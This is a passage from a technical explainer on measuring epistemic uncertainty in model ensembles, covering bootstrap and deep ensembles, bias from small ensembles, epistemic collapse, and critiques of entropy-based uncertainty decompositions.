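As data accumulate, the posterior over the model's parameters narrows to a bell curve around the true values (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). The variance of the parameters is the inverse Fisher information divided by n, the number of training examples. Fisher information measures how well an average example distinguishes between nearby parameter values. Combining this variance with the sensitivity of each class probability to the parameters gives the variance of class k's probability, σ_k²/n. EU is therefore proportional to 1/n.

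The simplest case is a model that gives every photo the same probability of cat, p, estimated from n labels. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. With two classes, the expansion divides this by 2p(1 − p), which leaves EU = 1/(2n) nats. With 100 labels, EU is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits, whatever p is. A fixed variance, though, adds more to EU when the true label is nearly certain. A standard deviation of 0.02 in the predicted probability contributes 0.0008 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.0042 nats at p = 0.95.

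Parameters refitted on bootstrap copies of the data also follow a normal distribution, centred on the fit to the full data and with the same variance as the posterior. The bootstrap EU therefore has the same leading term as the Bayesian EU, and Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the two approaches 1 as n grows. The proof covers both whole-number and Dirichlet weights. In a simulation with logistic regression, 100 bootstrap fits and 100 samples from the true posterior gave almost the same EU across the inputs.

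The theorem has twelve assumptions, several of which are hard for neural networks to meet. The model must be well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives exactly the true label probabilities. It must also be identifiable, meaning that only one setting does. But swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, changes the parameters without changing any prediction. Training must also come very close to the optimum. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks, and that the result may be weak when data are scarce.

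The expansion shows that a modern network is far from meeting these conditions. Averaged over inputs like the training data, its leading term is d/(2n) nats for a model with d parameters and n training examples, because the Fisher information cancels. ResNet-18, which Jain and Bates trained on CIFAR-10, has about 11 million parameters, and the training set has 50,000 images. The formula gives 110 nats, but EU for ten classes can't exceed 2.3 nats. The theorem therefore motivates using the bootstrap for such a network but doesn't guarantee that it works.

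### Separating the data from the seed

When a developer trains each member on a new bootstrap copy with a new seed, their disagreement has two causes. Jain and Bates separate them by training several seeds on each copy. Write p(D, s) for the prediction of a network trained on copy D with seed s, p̄(D) for the average over the seeds on that copy, and q for the average over everything. The bootstrap EU is

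EU = H(q) − avg_D avg_s H(p(D, s))

Subtracting and adding the average entropy of the p̄(D) splits this in two:

resampling part = H(q) − avg_D H(p̄(D))

seed part = avg_D [ H(p̄(D)) − avg_s H(p(D, s)) ]

The resampling part measures how much predictions differ between resampled copies of the training set, after averaging over seeds. The seed part measures how much predictions differ between networks trained on the same copy. Both are mutual informations, so neither can be negative, and they add up exactly to the bootstrap ensemble's epistemic uncertainty.

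Suppose two networks trained on one bootstrap copy of the data give cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and two trained on another copy give 0.6 and 0.2. The averages for the copies are 0.8 and 0.4, and the overall average is 0.6. The entropy of the overall average, H(q), is 0.97 bits, the mean entropy of the two copy averages is 0.85, and the mean entropy of the four networks is 0.76. The resampling part is therefore 0.12 bits and the seed part 0.09, which add up to an EU of 0.21.

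A deep ensemble has no resampling part, because all its members use the same data. Its EU has the same form as the seed part, but with the full training set instead of the bootstrap copies. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction between data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty, the variation that comes from the training process. They argue that existing methods give incomplete epistemic estimates because each captures only some of the variation and leaves out bias.

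Jain and Bates measured the two parts on four tasks, using Dirichlet weights. For three of the tasks, they made 25 bootstrap copies of the data and trained 25 networks on each, plus a deep ensemble of 25 on the full data, for a total of 650 networks per task. ImageNet took longer, about eight hours per network even with the photos shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so they used 10 copies and 10 seeds.

For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they trained the image network ResNet-18 from scratch. For ISIC, a set of 900 skin-lesion photos labelled benign or malignant, they used a small network on top of features from a pretrained one. For AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles in four categories, they fine-tuned a small pretrained language model. For each task, they plotted the resampling part against the seed part for every test input and fitted a line. A slope of 0.11 means that the resampling part tends to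 be about 11% as large as the seed part. The table gives the slopes as percentages.

| Task | Resampling part relative to seed part | Deep-ensemble EU relative to seed part | Rank correlation of deep-ensemble EU and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11% | 98% | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 30% | 92% | 0.94 |
| AG News | 37% | 88% | 0.97 |
| ISIC | 66% | 84% | 0.95 |

The seed part was larger on every task, and deep-ensemble EU came to 84–98% of it and ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. But if the bootstrap EU equals the seed part times one plus the first slope, the deep ensemble recovers roughly 88% of the bootstrap EU on CIFAR-10, 71% on ImageNet, 64% on AG News and only 51% on ISIC, the smallest data set.

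The resampling part is slightly too large, because averaging a copy's 25 networks doesn't remove all of the seed's influence. When disagreement is small, this adds about 1/25 to the first slope, or 1/10 for ImageNet. The corrected values would be around 0.07 for CIFAR-10 and 0.20 for ImageNet, which strengthens the finding that the seed matters more than resampling.

Two further checks gave the same ordering. With whole-number weights, the slope more than doubled to 0.24 on CIFAR-10, rose to 0.47 on AG News and fell slightly to 0.61 on ISIC. The theorem treats whole-number and Dirichlet weights as equivalent for large n, so the doubling is another sign that the network is far from the theorem's conditions. With Dirichlet weights and only 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, the slope was 0.21, but the rank correlation between deep-ensemble EU and the seed part fell from 0.94 to 0.79. A deep ensemble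 is therefore a less reliable stand-in for the seed part when data are scarce.

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large n, but the theorem doesn't show that the seed part is Bayesian uncertainty. It assumes that training comes so close to a single best solution that the seed makes a negligible difference. The seed part then vanishes, and the resampling part alone matches the Bayesian value. In the experiments, the seed part dominates, but the networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

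Networks trained from different seeds often settle on different solutions that fit the data about equally well. A Bayesian posterior would also give probability to these solutions, so disagreement between the networks can reflect a lack of information in the data. But training from random seeds isn't guaranteed to produce each solution as often as the posterior would, so the disagreement could be too large or too small.

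### More data or more members?

Because the seed part dominates, Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want less uncertain predictions may gain more from a bigger deep ensemble than from more data. This is partly right, because averaging M networks divides the prediction variance caused by the seeds by M, so going from 5 members to 25 cuts it to a fifth.

Measured EU tends to rise as members are added to the ensemble. EU describes how far the individual members lie from their average, and adding members doesn't bring them closer together. When disagreement is small, the expected EU of M members is about (M − 1)/M of the value for an unlimited ensemble, so going from 5 members to 25 raises it from 80% to 96% of that value. A developer who added members and watched EU to see whether this was helping would think it had made things worse.

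Accuracy better shows what the extra members achieve, but the evidence is mixed. On CIFAR-10, single networks averaged 83% and the ensemble of 25 reached 89%. On ImageNet, ten networks raised accuracy from 55% to 59%. But on AG News the ensemble and its average member both scored 94%, and on ISIC both scored 0.81 on a measure of how well the model ranks malignant lesions above benign ones. The seed part was also larger than the resampling part on those two tasks, yet averaging over the seeds brought no visible gain.

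The slopes also can't show how much more data would help, because new data can shrink both parts. If several solutions fit the current training set, new examples may rule some of them out, and networks from different seeds will then agree more. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, saw a similar effect in a deep ensemble that predicted diseases from hospital records. Their system refuses to predict when more than one disease remains plausible, and attributes the refusal to epistemic uncertainty if EU is at least as large as AU. It attributed fewer refusals to epistemic uncertainty when the training set was larger.

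A developer can test whether more data would help before paying for labels. The test is to train two ensembles with the same number of members, one on half of the existing data and one on all of it, and compare them on the same test inputs. If EU and the error rate are both substantially lower with the full data, more data will probably help. A developer can judge the value of extra members by comparing the accuracy of ensembles of different sizes, ignoring the change in EU.

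### Choosing a scheme

For logistic regression and other models with a single best solution, the bootstrap is the obvious choice because changing only the seed gives an EU of 0. Retraining these models is usually fast, so training 100 copies is practical. Dirichlet weights are safer than whole-number ones when a class has only a few examples, because a classic bootstrap copy can leave the class out entirely. Random forests have the bootstrap built in, so the main decision is how to treat small leaves. Requiring more examples per leaf limits the damage from the Laplace correction but makes the trees coarser.

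For a neural network trained from scratch on tens of thousands of examples or more, a deep ensemble is a sensible default. Its members keep their full accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it captured most of the bootstrap EU. With about a thousand examples, or when labels are much noisier in some classes than in others, it's worth varying both the data and the seed. Giving each member its own Dirichlet weights and its own seed takes no more training runs than a deep ensemble of the same size. Training several seeds on each reweighted copy of the data is necessary only to separate the data's contribution to EU from the seed's.

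A developer who isn't sure which case applies can train five networks on the full data and five more with both weights and seeds varied, then compare the average EU of the two groups. If the second group's average is only slightly higher, resampling adds little and the deep ensemble is enough. With so few networks this is a rough check, but it takes 10 training runs instead of 650.

In the ISIC and AG News experiments, every member started from the same pretrained network, so neither part of EU included uncertainty about what that network had learned. Starting some members from different pretrained networks, if suitable ones are available, can reveal this uncertainty, which varying the seed or the data used to train the members can't.

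If the budget allows only one network, shortcuts can estimate how its parameters would change under different data weights. Jain and Bates tried this on handwritten digits with influence functions, which approximate the effect of each training example without retraining. The resulting EU was about a tenth of that from randomly switching off parts of a network. They suspect that the shortcut misses the variation between training runs because it starts from a single run. If the budget allows even a few networks, training them separately is better.

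## How the number and size of the models change the epistemic term

An ensemble's EU depends on how many members it has and how large they are, even if the training data stay the same. Adding members tends to raise EU, because a small ensemble captures only part of the possible disagreement. Making the members larger often lowers EU, and researchers disagree about why.

### Why a small ensemble underestimates EU

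Training M networks from random seeds in effect draws M models from all those the training procedure could have produced. The EU computed from these M models is an estimate of the EU of that whole population, which an unlimited ensemble would give. The estimate is too low on average.

The (M − 1)/M rule mentioned earlier follows from the variance approximation. When members nearly agree, EU is proportional to the variance of their probabilities around the average. But the same M members determine that average, so it sits closer to them than the population's average does. If the population's variance is v, the average of M independent members has a variance of v/M, and the members' expected squared deviation from their own average is v − v/M. Therefore

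expected EU ≈ (1 − 1/M) × EU of an unlimited ensemble

which is 50% of the full value with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, reverse the effect by multiplying by M/(M − 1). They note that this isn't exact for their ensembles, whose members are generally not independent draws from one population.

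The approximation assumes small disagreements, but we can calculate the expected estimate exactly for one case of extreme disagreement. Suppose each member is certain of either cat or dog, with equal chance. An unlimited ensemble would split evenly, so the true EU is 1 bit. Two members agree half the time, giving an EU of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 1 bit, so the expected estimate is 0.50 bits. Five members split 5–0 with probability 1/16, 4–1 with probability 5/16 and 3–2 with probability 10/16. Those splits give 0, 0.72 and 0.97 bits, for an average of 0.83. With ten members the average is 0.92.

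AU has no such bias because it is a plain average over members, so the whole shortfall comes from TU. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that the expected shortfall equals the average KL divergence of the M-member averaged prediction from that of an unlimited ensemble. For independent members, expected EU therefore never falls as M grows.

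When every member is certain, the averaged prediction is a tally of votes, and computing TU is the old problem of estimating entropy from a sample. *To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) gives the leading term of the bias as −(m − 1)/(2N) nats, where m is the number of possible outcomes and N the number of observations. Here the outcomes are classes and the observations are members' votes, so the underestimate grows with the number of classes. If each member is certain of one of ten classes picked at random, the true EU is 3.32 bits, but the expected estimate is 1.95 bits with five members and 2.55 with ten.

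*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) reports the three terms for real networks, using ten-member ensembles and every five-member subset of them. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a deep ensemble had an average EU of 0.0585 with five members and 0.0706 with ten, while AU was 0.0480 and 0.0482. The five-member EU is 83% of the ten-member EU, whereas the factor 1 − 1/M predicts 0.8/0.9, or 89%.

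The prediction was better when the photos had very low resolution and the networks were much less certain, with five members giving 88% of the EU of ten. It fails for confident networks because their disagreement often consists of one member confidently predicting a different class from the rest. If such disagreement is rare, the expected EU of five members is only 77% of that of ten. In an even more extreme case, the experimenters drew ten models from a Bayesian approximation trained on 1% of MNIST. Each model was nearly certain, yet EU was high, so they must often have predicted different digits. The ratio was 76%, which matches the ten-class calculation (1.95/2.55). The paper calls its results "quite robust" to ensemble size, but EU is higher with ten members in every setting it tabulates.

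### Correcting the bias with the jackknife

The jackknife, a general method for reducing bias, estimates the shortfall from the ensemble itself. The developer recomputes TU with each member left out in turn, which requires no new training or predictions. Writing q₋ᵢ for the average prediction without member i,

corrected TU = M × H(q) − ((M − 1)/M) × Σᵢ H(q₋ᵢ)

corrected EU = corrected TU − AU

This works if the bias is roughly c/M for some constant c. Multiplying the full estimate by M gives a bias of c. The leave-one-out estimates have a bias of c/(M − 1), so multiplying their average by M − 1 also gives a bias of c. Subtracting the second result from the first cancels the bias.

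In input C from the worked examples, four members give cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.784 bits if one of the 0.9 members is left out, and 0.469 bits if the 0.5 member is left out. The corrected TU is therefore 4 × 0.722 − 0.75 × (3 × 0.784 + 0.469) = 0.77 bits, which raises EU from 0.12 to 0.17 bits. Multiplying the original EU by M/(M − 1) instead gives 0.16 bits.

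When each member is certain of either cat or dog at random, the corrected EU averages 1.00 bits with two members, 1.04 with five and 1.01 with ten, all close to the true value of 1. But the correction can be badly wrong on a single photo. With two members, it gives 0 when they agree and 2 bits when they disagree, although two classes allow at most 1 bit. This makes it better suited to averages over a test set than to decisions about one input. It also leaves EU at 0 whenever all members give the same probabilities, so it can't recover disagreement that is missing from the sample.

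Christensen and colleagues found that the correction kept average EU mostly flat as they added members, except when there were fewer members than classes, because the limit log₂ M still lowered EU. They also warn that dividing a corrected EU by a corrected TU doesn't give an unbiased estimate of EU's share.

Some estimators compute entropy from counts more accurately than the plain formula. La Torre and colleagues compared 18 estimators on simulated data and found that two, Chao-Shen and Chao-Wang-Jost, needed the fewest observations to approach the true value. These two could be used for an ensemble whose members are all nearly certain, because each member's prediction can then be counted as one outcome. They don't apply directly to members that spread their probability across classes.

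### Combinations of AU and EU that cannot occur

A finite ensemble also restricts which values of AU and EU can occur together. If AU is 0, every member is certain, and TU depends only on how the votes split. With five members and two classes, TU can then only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. A value in between requires at least one member to be less certain, which raises AU above 0.

Christensen and colleagues work out the smallest AU that each value of TU requires. With two members and two classes, the lowest AU comes from keeping one member certain of cat while the other gives dog a probability of s. With h(s) for the entropy of a two-way prediction with probabilities s and 1 − s,

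AU = h(s)/2

TU = h(s/2)

The table gives the results of these formulas, in bits, for some values of s from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (full disagreement).

| s | AU | TU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.234 | 0.286 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| 2/3 | 0.459 | 0.918 | 0.459 |
| 0.8 | 0.361 | 0.971 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a two-member ensemble has a total uncertainty of 0.286 bits, its aleatoric uncertainty is at least 0.234 bits, so its epistemic uncertainty is at most 0.052 bits. An ensemble of unlimited size could have the same total uncertainty with no aleatoric uncertainty if 5% of its members were certain of dog and the rest were certain of cat, but two members can't be split 5% to 95%.

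With M members, the boundary consists of several such curves. On each of them, M − 1 members are certain and one splits its probability between two classes. That member's entropy is at most 1 bit, so AU on the boundary is at most 1/M bits, or log(2)/M nats. All the impossible combinations have an AU below this limit, and the region they occupy shrinks as M grows.

The curve nearest the origin matters most for confident ensembles. Along it, all members start out certain of the same class, and one gradually switches to another. Suppose one of five members drops from 100% to 99% confidence. Its own entropy rises by 0.081 bits, which adds 0.016 to AU. The averaged prediction falls only to 99.8%, so TU is 0.021 and EU is 0.005. A small drop in one member's confidence therefore adds over three times as much to AU as to EU.

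With two classes, AU must exceed EU whenever TU is below 0.92 bits for two members, 0.38 for five or 0.15 for ten. The maximum share of TU that can be EU shrinks as TU falls. With five members, it is 31% at a TU of 0.1 bits and 20% at 0.01 bits. This limit alone can make AU exceed EU in a confident ensemble, so comparing the two is of little use for judging whether noise or ignorance is the larger problem.

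Christensen and colleagues prove that this is the true boundary for two classes and any number of members. They take two unsure members and move their probabilities apart by equal amounts. For example, if the members give cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, these become 1.0 and 0.7. The average stays at 0.85, so TU is unchanged, but the sum of the members' entropies falls from 1.19 to 0.88 bits. Repeating the step lowers AU until at most one member is unsure.

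For three or more classes, the 1/M limit has been proved for the curves themselves, and so has which curve has the lowest total uncertainty. Simulations support the conjecture that these curves form the boundary, but it has not been proved. *Minimum Entropy Coupling with Bottleneck* (2024) studies a related problem, whose best known solution is also conjectural.

### What happened in trained ensembles

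Christensen and colleagues then trained EfficientNet image classifiers of four sizes, from B0 with 4 million parameters to B6 with 41 million, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They treated the last three classes of each data set as unfamiliar to test whether high uncertainty identifies images from those classes. They used both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which creates ensemble members by switching off random parts of one network.

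Adding B0 networks to the ensemble increased EU's share of TU and made both AU and EU better at detecting the unfamiliar classes. Using larger networks reduced both terms while improving accuracy and detection. EU fell faster than AU, and its share dropped to about 20% of TU for the largest models. AU was often better than EU at detecting unfamiliar classes, though in theory EU is the term that should detect them.

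They conclude that a bigger ensemble mitigates the shrinking of EU, but their own correction suggests that adding members mainly measured existing disagreement more completely, without making the larger networks disagree more. Average EU was mostly flat once they had corrected for the number of members.

### Epistemic collapse

A drop in EU is welcome if a larger model has learned more. A drop that occurs while the model still lacks knowledge is called *epistemic collapse*. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, looked for it by varying the amount of training data and the network size together. They expected average EU to fall with more data and to rise with more parameters, since a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. They also expected it to be higher for unfamiliar inputs.

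Each ensemble had ten simple networks with two hidden layers. On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty (EU) fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, EU was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. This is the "hole" in the paper's title. Monte Carlo dropout gave broadly similar results. Accuracy didn't drop for the large networks, so the low EU wasn't a side effect of failed training.

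An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks had a related problem. Its EU rose with more training data until the set passed a thousand photos, then fell. With the smallest training sets, EU also barely differed between photos the ensemble classified correctly and those it got wrong.

The hole also affected the detection of unfamiliar images. Fellaji and Pennerath ranked CIFAR-10 photos and photos of house numbers by EU, expecting the house numbers to score higher. The ranking was worse than chance for large networks trained on few photos. It was also worse than chance for small networks trained on many photos, where there is no hole, and they had no explanation for this. Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data.

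They left the cause open. In a follow-up the same year, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) argue that the fault lies in how poorly deep ensembles approximate the Bayesian posterior, not in mutual information itself. They added a training penalty, the "conflictual loss", which restored the expected behaviour without reducing accuracy. If they are right, the hole comes from sampling too few plausible models, and training the members better could fix it.

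EU may not rise with model size as expected, because a larger network also comes with different assumptions about which functions are likely. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent trend. EU fell with size in vision transformers, while in ResNets it rose under one Bayesian training method and stayed roughly flat under Monte Carlo dropout. Collapse can also occur in models of ordinary size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports it in ensembles of standard-sized networks for graph data, whose members had different weights but computed nearly the same function.

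### Averaging inside a large network

Andreas Kirsch proposed in 2024 that a large network may contain many partial models whose outputs it combines, so that it already behaves like an ensemble. He calls this implicit ensembling. Each large network would then average away much of the disagreement among its partial models before anyone compares its predictions with those of the other networks.

The effect is easy to produce deliberately with an ensemble of ensembles. If each member is the average of S independent networks, the variance between members is 1/S of the variance between single networks, and EU falls by roughly the same factor. Kirsch tested this on a small curve-fitting problem with ten sub-ensembles, and EU collapsed as each sub-ensemble grew. He also found lower EU in wider single networks, which Christensen and colleagues describe as consistent with his hypothesis.

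The same arithmetic applies to random forests. When disagreement is small, making each member a forest of 100 trees instead of a single tree reduces EU to roughly a hundredth of its value. The trees still differ as much, but most of their disagreement is averaged out within each forest before EU is computed.

Suppose each member is now the average of five of the earlier networks that choose cat or dog at random. An unlimited ensemble of these members still has a TU of 1 bit. But each member's prediction is now the vote split of its five networks, so AU is 0.83 bits, the expected entropy already computed for five votes, and EU is 0.17. With ten networks per member, AU is 0.92 and EU is 0.08. Averaging within members has moved most of the uncertainty from the epistemic term to the aleatoric term, although the data and the underlying networks are the same.

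Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a similar result for random-feature regression, a simplified neural network that predicts a number and trains only its last layer. They consider models with more features than training examples. Without regularisation, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. With a little regularisation, the predictions are nearly the same. Without regularisation, the variance between members therefore measures how far a model of limited width is, on average, from the infinitely wide model. This reflects how much the prediction would change with more capacity rather than with more data.

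In one special case, with Gaussian features and no regularisation, the variance is proportional to 1/(W − n − 1), where W is the number of features and n the number of training examples. With 100 examples, going from 200 features to 400 cuts the variance to about a third. It approaches 0 as W grows, however little can be learned about the true function from the 100 examples. The variance still ranks inputs as a Bayesian model would in this case, but it generally doesn't with more realistic features.

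The starting weights can also determine how much members disagree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses a linear model with more parameters than examples. Training doesn't change the weights in directions that the training inputs don't cover, so members keep their initial differences in those directions. If the starting weights have standard deviation α and the Bayesian prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the Bayesian value. Doubling α would quadruple the ensemble's variance without any change in the data. A small EU may therefore also be due to a small starting scale, which developers choose to make training work rather than to match a prior.

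### What the two explanations leave open

The boundary that Christensen and colleagues describe limits EU when a small ensemble is confident, but it doesn't explain why larger networks become so confident, or why an ensemble's EU falls well below the limit. The limit also disappears as M grows, so it can't be the reason if EU stays small with hundreds of members. Christensen and colleagues say that the boundary contributes to collapse but is not the only cause.

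Implicit ensembling can reduce EU for any number of members. But averaging inside a network leaves TU roughly unchanged and moves EU into AU, as in the cat-or-dog example. In the EfficientNet experiments, AU fell as well, so something besides averaging must have made the larger networks more confident. Implicit ensembling also doesn't explain why one training method in Rosso and colleagues' tests produced higher EU in larger ResNets, or why small networks trained on many photos had lower EU on unfamiliar images.

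An ensemble's EU can fall even as it reveals a larger share of what its members get wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a language model's avoidable error into the part that averaging several models removes, which depends on their disagreement, and the part that remains. Across several model families, disagreement fell in proportion to model size raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by 17% to 37%. The remaining error fell faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable error.

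This is compatible with EU's falling share of TU in the EfficientNet tests, because TU also includes AU. But it depends on an estimate of the unavoidable error, which is uncertain for language. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly measured the improvement from averaging log probabilities, but EU followed similar trends.

Sharing part of the training between members saves computing time but reduces their disagreement. In experiments, members that separated halfway through training lost about 63% of the disagreement that fully independent ones would have. Training only small add-on modules (LoRA adapters) on a shared network cut disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train all the weights. A low EU from such members may therefore be due more to their shared training than to how well the training data support the prediction.

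### Choosing M and comparing ensembles

Five members are a reasonable minimum for ranking inputs, and adding more usually helps a little. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) tested methods that derive sets of plausible probabilities from an ensemble. Going from five members to ten raised one method's score for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.943 to 0.953 on house numbers and from 0.879 to 0.886 on ImageNet, which are small gains for twice the training compute.

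Using EU as a quantity in bits requires more members. Even ten members give only about 90% of the full value when disagreement is mild, and less when members are confident or there are many classes. M should also be large enough that log₂ M is well above any EU the developer expects.

Detecting rare disagreement on a single input requires the most members. If a tenth of all possible members would confidently predict a different class, an ensemble of five has a 59% chance of including none of them, and an ensemble of ten has a 35% chance. It takes 29 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Where missing such a case would have serious consequences, five networks are too few, even if their average EU over the test set looks stable.

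A developer who has trained ten members can check the effect of M without training more by computing the average EU for random groups of three, five and eight members. If average EU is still rising steeply at ten, its value in bits isn't reliable yet. Fewer members are enough to rank inputs if the smaller groups flag the same inputs as the full ensemble.

EU values from ensembles of different sizes aren't directly comparable. A developer who sets an alarm at 0.2 bits with five members and then moves to ten will get more alarms on the same photos and will have to reset the threshold. The simplest way to compare a five-member ensemble with a ten-member one is to compute EU for groups of five members from the larger ensemble and average the results.

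No equally simple correction works for networks of different sizes. If a developer replaces a small network with a large one and EU halves, the new members may have learned more, average more internally, or have started from weights on a different scale. Multiplying EU by a constant can't separate these causes. The developer should compare the two ensembles' error rates on the same labelled test set, including kinds of input that were rare in training, and use the results to choose a new EU threshold for the larger model.

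## Whether the terms behave as measures of noise and ignorance should

Even if an ensemble had unlimited members that together represented exactly what the training data support, the formulas for AU and EU might not measure noise and ignorance. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer et al., 2023) is the best-known case against them. Much of it holds up, but one of its formal results is wrong, and no measure can meet all its requirements.

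### Six required properties

Wimmer and colleagues list properties that they think any measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should have. In plain words:

- **Non-negativity:** no term is below 0.
- **Certainty:** EU is 0 when belief rests entirely on one set of class probabilities.
- **Maximum:** EU and TU are highest when belief is uniform, so that every possible set of class probabilities is equally plausible.
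- **Spreading:** EU and TU don't fall when belief spreads out around the same average. A strict version requires them to rise.
- **Centring:** AU and TU don't fall when belief keeps its shape but its average moves closer to even class probabilities. This also has a strict version.
- **Shifting:** EU stays the same when belief keeps its shape and only its average moves.

EU is never negative and is 0 when all members agree, so the entropy terms have the first two properties, but problems begin with the third.

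### Beliefs about a coin

An example with two classes is enough to show that a property fails, so the example here is a coin toss. Each ensemble member gives a probability of heads, and a very large ensemble can represent any belief about that probability. The table gives the exact values of the terms, in bits, for four beliefs from the paper.

| Belief about the probability of heads | TU | AU | EU |
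|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 |

For a uniform belief about the probability of heads from 0 to 1, AU is the average binary entropy over that range, which is 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.72 bits. The average probability of heads is 0.5, so TU is 1 bit and EU is the remaining 0.28 bits. People commonly use a uniform belief to express complete ignorance, yet AU, the noise term, makes up nearly three quarters of the total uncertainty.

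EU reaches its maximum of 1 bit for someone who knows the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. That person knows much more about the coin than someone with a uniform belief. EU therefore fails the maximum property, and Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

TU depends only on the average prediction, so it is 1 bit for every belief symmetric around 0.5, including certainty that the coin is fair. Spreading belief around the same average leaves TU unchanged, so TU satisfies the weak version of the spreading property but not the strict one.

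The last two rows of the table test shifting. Both beliefs are uniform over a range of width 0.4, but EU is higher for the range further from the centre. The paper prints the two values as 0.04 and 0.08, but the second is wrong. Both beliefs have a variance of 0.4²/12, or 0.0133. Under the variance approximation, dividing this by 2p(1 − p) and converting to bits gives an EU of about 0.038 bits at an average of 0.5 and 0.042 bits at 0.65. EU therefore fails the shifting property in this example, but it rises by about a tenth rather than doubling as the printed values imply.

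The failure is much larger for probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Two members at 0.4 and 0.6 have an EU of 0.029 bits. Two members at 0.8 and 1 are just as far apart, but their EU is 0.108 bits, nearly four times as much.

AU can also violate the centring property, although the paper reports no such failure. Suppose four members give heads a probability of 0.35 and a fifth gives 0.95, for an average of 0.47. Raising every probability by 0.03 brings the average to 0.5, yet AU falls from 0.805 to 0.795 bits. The fifth member's probability is now 0.98, and its entropy falls by more than the entropies of the other four rise in total.

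### A mistaken result about spreading beliefs

According to Proposition 4 of the paper, EU also fails the spreading property. This would be the most damaging failure, because ensemble members could then move further apart around the same average while EU decreased.

The paper's example moves from a belief split equally between 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform belief from 0 to 1. This isn't a spread around the same average, because the average falls from 0.70 to 0.50. EU also rises in the example, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits, as the property requires.

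EU always has this property, because entropy is concave. Suppose we replace each member with several new ones whose average is the old member. The overall average stays the same, so TU does too. The new members' average entropy is lower than the old member's entropy unless they are all identical to it, so AU falls. EU is TU minus AU, so it rises, which proves even the strict version.

For example, suppose an ensemble has two members, at 0.4 and 0.6. If members at 0.3 and 0.5 replace the first, and members at 0.5 and 0.7 replace the second, TU stays at 1 bit, AU falls from 0.971 to 0.941, and EU roughly doubles from 0.029 to 0.059.

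Later the same year, four of the paper's five authors corrected the claim in a footnote to *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2023), writing that it "seems to be incorrect" and referring to a proof of their own. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) give a more general argument in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. They write EU as a Jensen gap, the average value of a convex function minus its value at the average. For the entropy terms, the convex function is negative entropy. No Jensen gap can shrink when belief spreads around a fixed average, so the result also covers measures built from many other loss functions.

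Exact EU and the per-class sum of Toure and Stephens (2026) both always rise when belief spreads. Toure and Stephens repeat the mistake of thinking that exact EU doesn't, citing Proposition 4, and so count this property as an advantage of their sum.

### Why adding the terms is disputed

Wimmer and colleagues accept that the aleatoric and epistemic terms add up to the predictive entropy, but they doubt that the sum means anything when the aleatoric term is itself computed from uncertain beliefs.

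With a uniform belief about the coin, AU is 0.72 bits. The true noise is 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0 if it has two heads, so AU isn't an upper or a lower bound on the true noise. AU also looks more precise than it should, because someone who knows nothing about the coin can say only that the noise is between 0 and 1 bit.

A uniform belief can also express real knowledge. If a machine makes coins with every bias equally often, the average noise of its coins really is 0.72 bits. Someone holding a single coin of unknown origin would calculate the same number. Because the same probability distribution represents both situations, the paper suggests that other ways of representing ignorance, such as sets of probability distributions, may be needed.

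The formal argument against adding the terms starts with a learner that has seen no data. It is as ignorant as it can be, so ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, they are equal, and subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of 0, even though the coin may well be fair. When there is true noise, ideal measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore can't sum to the total, and the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on that noise. As data accumulate, the total should approach the true noise from above and the difference from below.

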